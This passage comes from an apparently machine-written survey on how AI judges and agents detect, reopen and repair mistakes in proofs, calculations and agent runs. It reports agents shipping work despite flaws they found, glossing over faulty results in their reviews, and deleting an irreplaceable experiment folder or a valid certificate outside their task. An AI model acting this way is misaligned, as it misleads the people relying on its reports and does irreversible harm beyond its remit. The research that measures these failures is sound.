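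The false rejections came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two of the three rejected proofs answered a question about a matrix described as positive semi-definite, and they divided by its diagonal entries. The judge was right that the definition allows zeros there, but specialists assume that this matrix has none, so the rejections were mistaken. An expert could settle such a dispute with one sentence.

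Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussions of these problems. If it had not, a well-worded prompt to a strong model did better than the elaborate procedure.

### A repair that removed only the error message

Research agents also approve mistakes in ordinary calculations. Fei and colleagues gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and scaffold, and used a model judge to classify the failures in the 800 runs. In one run, an agent using qwen3.7-max compared weather forecasts with the observed weather.

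The agent needed the typical size of the forecast errors, averaged over a grid of the Earth. Grid cells near the poles cover less area, so each latitude has a weight *w*. The mean squared error is

(sum of *w* × error²) / (sum of the weights × number of times × number of longitudes)

and its square root is the typical error. The data covered 727 times, 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes, in that order. The agent's first program had the last two in the wrong order, so it stopped with an error message when it tried to apply the weights. The agent corrected the weights in the numerator, and the program ran. The denominator still used the old order, so it contained 121 where it should have had 240.

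This inflated the mean squared error by a factor of about 1.98 and its square root by a factor of about 1.41. For five-day forecasts by Aurora, an AI weather model, the agent reported a typical error of 37.9 metres in the height of a pressure level, when the correct figure was about 26.9 metres. The errors for every forecast were inflated by the same factor, so the rankings and percentage differences were still right and the results looked reasonable. The agent did not question them in its final review.

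A simple test would have exposed the fault. If every forecast is wrong by exactly 10 metres, the typical error must be 10 metres, but this program would give 14.1. The agent had relied on the error message to detect the fault, and its partial repair removed the message. Relying on error messages caused the same problem in Ishay and Lee's loop.

*When Agents Implement Systems* (2026) reports a similar lapse. A program had taken 242 seconds to process one document, so an agent changed it. The agent then tested the change only on a smaller document and declared it effective.

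The weather case is unusually good evidence that the error caused the wrong answer, because anyone can change one number in the formula and get the right one. Logs of failed runs seldom allow such a clean test. But this is a single run, which Fei and colleagues selected to illustrate a type of failure.

A review can also endorse the faulty step. In another run, an agent using minimax-m3 calculated a study's statistical power, the chance that the study will detect a real effect. Its formula included an extra factor of six, which raised the result to 23%, when the standard formula gives roughly 8% to 14%. The agent's review called the power analysis the paper's strongest contribution and criticised a minor point that the paper had already qualified.

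In a third run, an agent reported that a simple model had predicted energy use 22.4% better than a neural network. In its review, the agent noted that the network had almost certainly not trained properly and called the main finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with that finding. Fei and colleagues found that agents identified a serious flaw and delivered the work anyway in 82.5% of the runs. The scaffolds did not make the report depend on the review, whereas QED sends a proof back when a check fails.

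### What a proof checker leaves open

Unless it has a bug, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Such a checker would have stopped the field theory argument, because the "fundamental result" would have needed its own formal proof or would have appeared openly as an assumption. Lean also lets a writer mark an unproved step with a placeholder, which helps when repairing a proof one part at a time.

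Lean does not check whether the formal theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove. In the customer example, a programmer could add the assumption that every row is a different customer, and Lean would accept a proof that revenue per customer is 50. Contradictory assumptions are even more dangerous, because any statement follows from them.

In one of QED's five successes, the proof was correct but the problem was badly stated. Experts asked for a weight function, a tool for studying wave equations, that satisfied a list of conditions. With Claude Opus 4.6 as both prover and judge, QED produced a function and a complete proof in the first round. The experts then realised that the function was a degenerate case, which their conditions were too weak to exclude. After they strengthened the conditions, QED found a function that met them. Lean would have accepted a formal version of the first proof.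 QED's word-by-word comparison would not have caught the flaw either, because the proof matched the problem as written.

A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) includes this step. One copy of GPT-5 writes proofs and another criticises them until it accepts one. GPT-5 then translates that proof into Lean, a person compares the assumptions and conclusion with the original theorem, and Lean checks the formal proof. If neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the formal proof establishes the intended theorem, even if the informal proof contains errors.

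Le Duc and Liberti reported solutions to five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But in November 2025 they warned that nobody should yet treat any of the proofs as correct, because translating and checking them was taking much longer than expected. Until that work is finished, the proofs have only GPT-5's approval, and GPT-5 can miss the same kinds of error as any other model judge.

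They also worry that a formal proof could have wrong assumptions that nobody notices. The mistake would be especially hard to catch because people would know that a proof checker had approved the proof. *Maestro* (2026), a more recent system for writing formal proofs, includes a safeguard for a related case, in which an agent claims to have disproved the theorem it was meant to prove. A model judge must read the formal statements and disregard their labels and comments. It must reject a disproof that depends on an extra condition or leaves out one of the theorem's assumptions, even if the proof checker has accepted every step.

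## Trials of methods for reopening approved work

Starting again, as QED sometimes does after a rejected proof, takes a lot of computation and can lose the parts that were right. A system could keep those parts if it could identify where the mistake began and which later work depends on it. Researchers have tested several ways to do this. Because approved work is usually correct, a fair trial also has to count how much correct work a method breaks.

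### Returning to the first wrong thought

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Thought-ICS. The model writes one complete thought at a time and marks where each one ends. If a judge decides the final answer is wrong, the model rereads its numbered thoughts and names the first bad one. The system deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains. VGB can also return to an early step, but only by deleting one step at a time.

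In one example, a model answered a physics question about decaying particles incorrectly and marked step 10 as the mistake. It continued from step 9 and reached the same wrong answer, because the real mistake, an inequality set up backwards in step 6, was still in the text. It then marked step 6, continued from step 5, and reached the right answer.

The tests covered eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In the main test, the system used the correct answer to tell the model that it was wrong, but not where. Samanta and colleagues report gains of 20% to 40% over ordinary reasoning. Part of this came from the format of writing thought by thought, which raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average before any correction. On AIME problems, the format alone raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 21% to 61%, and correction then raised it to 72%. The format may have helped partly by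 allowing longer solutions, since ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens and each thought had its own allowance.

The reported accuracies imply that correction by itself added about 19 points on average across the models and five sets of problems. The answer key accounts for some of this gain, as it did in the early refinement loops that stopped at the correct answer. The gain was 26 points on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, where a few retries can succeed by luck, and 11 points on AIME, where guessing rarely works.

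Samanta and colleagues also checked whether the models went back far enough to remove the first mistake. Three stronger models labeled the first bad thought in each solution, although all three agreed on only 51% of the solutions. By these labels, the models removed the first mistake about 65% of the time, compared with 42% when the solution was ordinary unbroken text. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if the first mistake was gone, but the absolute difference was only about five percentage points per attempt, so most new attempts still failed even then.

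The results were much worse when the model judged its own answers. The table shows four rules for deciding whether to reopen an answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the initial accuracy above which each rule does more harm than good.

| Rule for reopening an answer | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict says "wrong" | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
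| Any of nine verdicts says "wrong" | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine verdicts say "wrong" | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine verdicts say "wrong" | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

Requiring all nine verdicts reduced the damage and the repairs by similar proportions, so it barely changed the break-even point.

Most of the damage occurred when the loop ended without approval. When the judge rejected an answer but the model could not find a bad thought, 51.3% of the answers that had started out right ended up wrong. The figure was 77.4% when the loop ran out of rounds, but only 2.5% when the judge eventually approved an answer. Samanta and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that restores the first answer whenever the loop ends without approval.

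For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, correction without the safeguard lowered accuracy from 61% to 30%, while correction with it raised accuracy to 63%. Across all models and six problem sets, correction with the safeguard added an average of only about 1.3 points, so nearly all of the 19-point gain depended on knowing which answers were wrong.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A judge that stops at the first step it rejects may flag the step where an error becomes visible instead of the step that caused it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this with a method called PRO.

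PRO checks whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step supports the next one. For example, "Count the rows: 1,200" might pass the first check but fail the second if the next step lists 1,000 distinct account numbers. PRO splits such a passage into smaller steps and checks it again. It then selects about five steps that may have caused the inconsistency, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. A model uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

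The researchers compared PRO with three other methods on 400 solutions to school mathematics problems and 450 chains of medical reasoning. GoV only checks forward, PARC records the premises of each step, and the third and simplest method judges the whole solution at once. The table gives averages over four models, calculated from the reported results.

| Method | Mathematics: first error located | Mathematics: right solutions cleared | Medicine: first error located | Medicine: right solutions cleared |
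|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 65% | 91% | 25% | 78% |
| PARC | 67% | 83% | 26% | 81% |
| GoV | 72% | 95% | 26% | 77% |
| PRO | 74% | 93% | 37% | 70% |

PRO's advantage in mathematics was small. In medicine, it located many more errors but also wrongly flagged 30% of the correct solutions, compared with 23% for GoV. Looking for an earlier origin for an error gives a judge more chances to find fault with sound steps.

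On an arithmetic task with adjustable depth, PRO scored slightly lower than GoV at the shallowest level (98.4% against 99.4%) but clearly higher at the deepest (56.5% against 46.6%). One would expect this if long chains allow more steps between an error and its first visible effect. PRO needs at least two checks per step, plus the rewrites.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, studied systems that retrieve documents and then reason in stages, comparing each stage's output with both the original evidence and the previous stage's output. This comparison detected 89.4% of errors that spread from stage to stage, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% and a delay of about 215 milliseconds per stage. If one run in ten contained such an error, about a third of the alarms would be false. The method also assumes that the original evidence is sound. Mishra partly addresses this by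 using a summary of three retrieved documents as a second reference, but all three could contain the same mistake.

### Records of what depends on what

Once someone finds the mistake, the system still has to work out which later results to withdraw. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, does this by recording a justification for every belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes each belief as either IN (accepted) or OUT, with a justification linking it to the beliefs that support it. When a supporting belief goes OUT, the system follows the links and withdraws any belief that no longer has a valid justification.

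The customer example might look like this:

| Belief | Justification | After withdrawing A |
|---|---|---|
| A. Each row is a different customer | Assumption | OUT |
| B. The table has 1,200 rows | Query | IN |
| C. Revenue is 60,000 | Accounts | IN |
| D. There are 1,200 customers | A and B | OUT |
| E. Revenue per customer is 50 | C and D | OUT |
| F. Revenue exceeds the target of 55,000 | C | IN |

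The system withdraws the average (E) but keeps the comparison with the target (F), because F does not depend on the number of customers (D). If D had a second justification, such as a separate count from the billing department, D and E would stay IN.

The links also help to trace a contradiction. If a query finds 1,000 distinct account numbers, the result conflicts with D, and the system can follow D back to A and B. Doyle's method uses dependency-directed backtracking to look for the smallest set of assumptions to withdraw. Here it would withdraw A, since B is a direct observation.

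Current systems apply the same idea to text written by models. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) tested it on a knowledge graph of 24,381 items that agents had built from research papers. Each item carries labels for the sources that support it. When a source is retracted, the system compares these labels with the list of retracted sources. The comparison took 1 to 21 milliseconds and required no model calls.

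Ordinary deletion removed only claims taken directly from a retracted paper. In one real case, it left behind an inferred link and a summary that rested entirely on retracted evidence. Neither mentioned the paper, so a search for its title would have missed them. The labels marked the link for deletion. In another case, they correctly kept an item that a valid paper still supported, and five attempts to derive it again all agreed.

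*Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies a similar check to conversations. The check accepts a new statement only if every recorded premise it depends on, directly or indirectly, still holds. The paper proves that the check always gives the right result for the recorded dependencies, but not that the record is complete.

Making the record complete is the harder problem. In *PACMI* (2026), a truth maintenance system for agents' memories, a language model has to infer how new evidence relates to each stored memory, so it can miss a connection or invent one. PARC's results in the PRO trial also suggest that recording premises isn't enough to find an error, since PARC did no better than GoV at locating errors on either set. An agent that never notices its assumption about the rows won't write down belief A. Its record would then show that the count depends only on the query, and nobody could withdraw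 the assumption by name.

### Placeholders for the parts that fail

A system can also avoid approving a doubtful part in the first place. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that does this for formal proofs. MathEye starts with a draft by a language model. Whenever Lean rejects a fragment, MathEye replaces it with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step, and checks the rest. If the error remains, it replaces the larger block around the fragment.

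One of their examples is a theorem about odd functions. The draft relied on two facts that Lean could not confirm from the code: that *f*(0) = 0, and that the integral of the derivative from 0 to *x* equals *f*(*x*) − *f*(0). With placeholders for both, Lean could confirm that the next statement followed from them:

*f*(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ *f*′(*t*) d*t*

MathEye then graphs which statements depend on which and looks for the set of open statements that would complete the proof with the least human effort. Here it asked a mathematician only whether the equation above holds, instead of asking about both facts separately.

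MathEye completed 28 of 30 proofs from graduate-level examinations with mathematics students answering the questions. Five automated systems together completed 6 in a single attempt and 9 when they could revise their proofs using Lean's error messages. The dependence graph reduced the total number of questions from 416 to 187. The median proof needed five answers and about three minutes of a student's time.

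The comparison is unequal because the automated systems had no human help. They were also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might complete more of these proofs alone. The trial does show that many rejected drafts had a usable outline, so discarding them would have wasted good work, but MathEye can't repair a draft whose outline is wrong.

The students' answers could also entrench errors. When a student says yes, MathEye adds the statement to the proof as a certified assumption, and Lean checks only what follows from it, so a mistaken yes would become a premise that nobody proves. The students spent about half a minute on each question. Asking about a more general statement reduces the number of questions, but a wrong answer then affects more of the proof.

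An agent could similarly write the average as 60,000/*n* and continue with the report until someone confirmed the number of customers. This would delay the final answer, but no later result could depend on the figure 1,200 unnoticed.

### Restarting an agent

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can go back and fix it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* analysed 2,518 runs on software, terminal and science tasks. Of the runs that contained a mistake, agents recovered from the first one and solved the task in only 30.5%. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Some of this difference is probably due to harder parts of the tasks, where agents would have made several mistakes anyway.

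The best of six judges found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in about half of these runs. A system that returned to the step a judge named would therefore often keep the original mistake. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) proposes marking a range of suspect steps and returning to the first one. This wastes some work but makes it more likely that the system goes back far enough.

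Restarting from the beginning avoids the need to find the exact step, but the system still has to decide when to give up on a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measured when this is worthwhile. The researchers took 47 failed runs by an agent that repaired software, restored the agent's files at many points, and let it continue repeatedly from each. The share of continuations that succeeded gave *V*, the chance of success after *t* steps. They compared it with *R*, the chance that a fresh run would succeed in the steps that remained, and restarted at the first point where

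*R* − *V* ≥ 0.1

The researchers estimated that this rule would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the first mistake a judge reported would lower it by 3 to 8 points, depending on which of four judges was used, and always restarting at step 10 would lower it by 7 points. The two newest judges reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, so following their advice would have discarded good work. These estimates are biased towards the measured rule, because the researchers assumed it would never restart a run that was going to succeed.

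They then carried out 240 real restarts at the points chosen by the rule. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. The average restart came at step 7 of a possible 100, so little work was lost. But measuring the chances of success took an average of 331 continuations per run, far too many for ordinary use. For a weaker agent, the rule's calculated gain was only 5 points, because a fresh attempt was also likely to fail.

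A cheaper option is to run an agent several times and choose one complete run. *Locating Hidden Failures* tested this with Scout, a small model trained to find the first mistake in a run. With about five runs per task, Scout's choices succeeded on 90.2% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. With about three runs per task on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, they succeeded on 78.0%, only 1.2 points above the best single agent listed. Like repeated sampling, this approach never reopens a run, so it avoids both the old context and the problem of choosing which step to reopen.

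An agent could restore an earlier state and keep a note about what went wrong, which might combine the advantages of both. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes this approach and presents five selected runs. In three, the agent succeeded after going back. In the other two, it kept failing because it returned to the wrong point or drew the wrong lesson. A note can also bring part of the failed attempt back into the context, which the experiments on contextual drag suggest could lead to similar errors.

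Trials of repairs need a control in which the agent resumes from the same point without the repair. *MASIF* (2026) uses this design for teams of agents. It restores each run to just before a suspect step, then continues once with the original step and once with a corrected version. It also includes runs that originally succeeded, so it can measure how often intervening makes a successful run fail.

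### What a restart cannot undo

The effects of an agent's actions may outlast the run. *Locating Hidden Failures* found 65 unsafe actions in its logs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The tests still scored the task as solved. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

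Without a snapshot, even a new run in the same environment would start with the folder already missing.

Rebuilding an earlier state by repeating the agent's commands is also unreliable. In the restart study, this reproduced 74% of the runs exactly, and the rest printed values that changed each time. The commands ran in isolated containers without network access, so this method would probably be less reliable in an environment that other people and programs are also changing.

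### Correct work damaged by false accusations

Making agents more willing to reopen their work also makes it easier to persuade them to change correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks. In each task, the work was correct and the agent had evidence of this, either from an earlier session or from having just done the work itself. A message, file or instruction then wrongly attributed a later problem to that work. The agent couldn't access the facts that would have shown whether the work was at fault, so the right response was to leave it unchanged and ask for more information.

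The 14 models damaged correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%.

In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate for a connection problem. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections. It removed the certificate anyway, which would make all 60 test connections fail. Such cases were common among the stronger models. In about 59% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 caused damage, it had first cited the evidence for the existing work.

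The amount of damage also depended on the scaffold, the program surrounding the model. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, but MiniMax-M3 did less damage in OpenCode than in Claude Code.

Agents did not rely on the evidence more when they had just completed the work themselves. The share of runs in which they used it to defend their work was 7 points lower for new work than for inherited work, although average damage was about a point lower. This can be reconciled with the attachment to earlier answers that Kumaran and colleagues found, because their models also overreacted to opposing advice, and an accusation from a manager or colleague is a strong form of such advice.

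Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards with two models in four scaffolds. The first was an instruction not to reverse verified work without new evidence that the agent could check in the workspace. The second blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action again. The third blocked them only when the recent log contained signs that the agent was accepting blame without cause or ignoring evidence.

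| Safeguard | Runs accepting the accusation | Runs damaging correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Instruction to require evidence | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Block on destructive actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Block triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

Every accusation in this trial was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how many justified corrections the safeguards would prevent. The instruction should allow a correction when the agent can check the evidence, as with the duplicate customers, where it can run a query and see the repeated accounts. But it could preserve a real mistake when the evidence is in a system the agent can't reach.

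### Repairs, damage and cost

The trials use different measures, so the table below cannot rank the methods, but it shows what each gains and what it costs.

| Method | Repairs or net gain | Damage to right work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought-ICS with an answer key | About 19 points | None, since it reopens only wrong answers | About 2,600 tokens per problem |
| Thought-ICS with one verdict of its own | Repairs 6.2% of wrong answers | Breaks 10.9% of right answers | A verdict each round, plus rewriting |
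| Placeholders and human answers | 28 of 30 proofs, against 9 for automated systems | Keeps the parts Lean accepted | Median of 5 questions and 3 minutes |
| Restart at the measured point | 39% success, against 26% for continuing | Assumed to be none | 331 continuations to measure each run |
| Restart where a judge saw a mistake | Net loss of 3 to 8 points | The newest judges flagged 8 of 10 successful runs | One reading of the log and a fresh run |
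| Scout's choice among complete runs | 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench | May pass over a successful run | About five runs per task |

Reopening approved work is riskier than revising first drafts, because more of it is right. When half the drafts are wrong, 29 of every 100 answers approved by the MATH-500 judge from the first section are wrong. If Thought-ICS then reopened approved answers on its own single verdict, it would repair about two of the 29 wrong answers and break about eight of the 71 right ones, at the average rates in the table.

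The safeguard that restores the first answer would prevent most of that damage, but it would repair few errors. A larger gain requires a better reason to reopen an answer than another opinion from the same model, such as a failed test, a retracted source or a count of distinct account numbers. When such evidence exists, it takes little effort to use, and dependency records can then limit the repair to the results that relied on the mistake.
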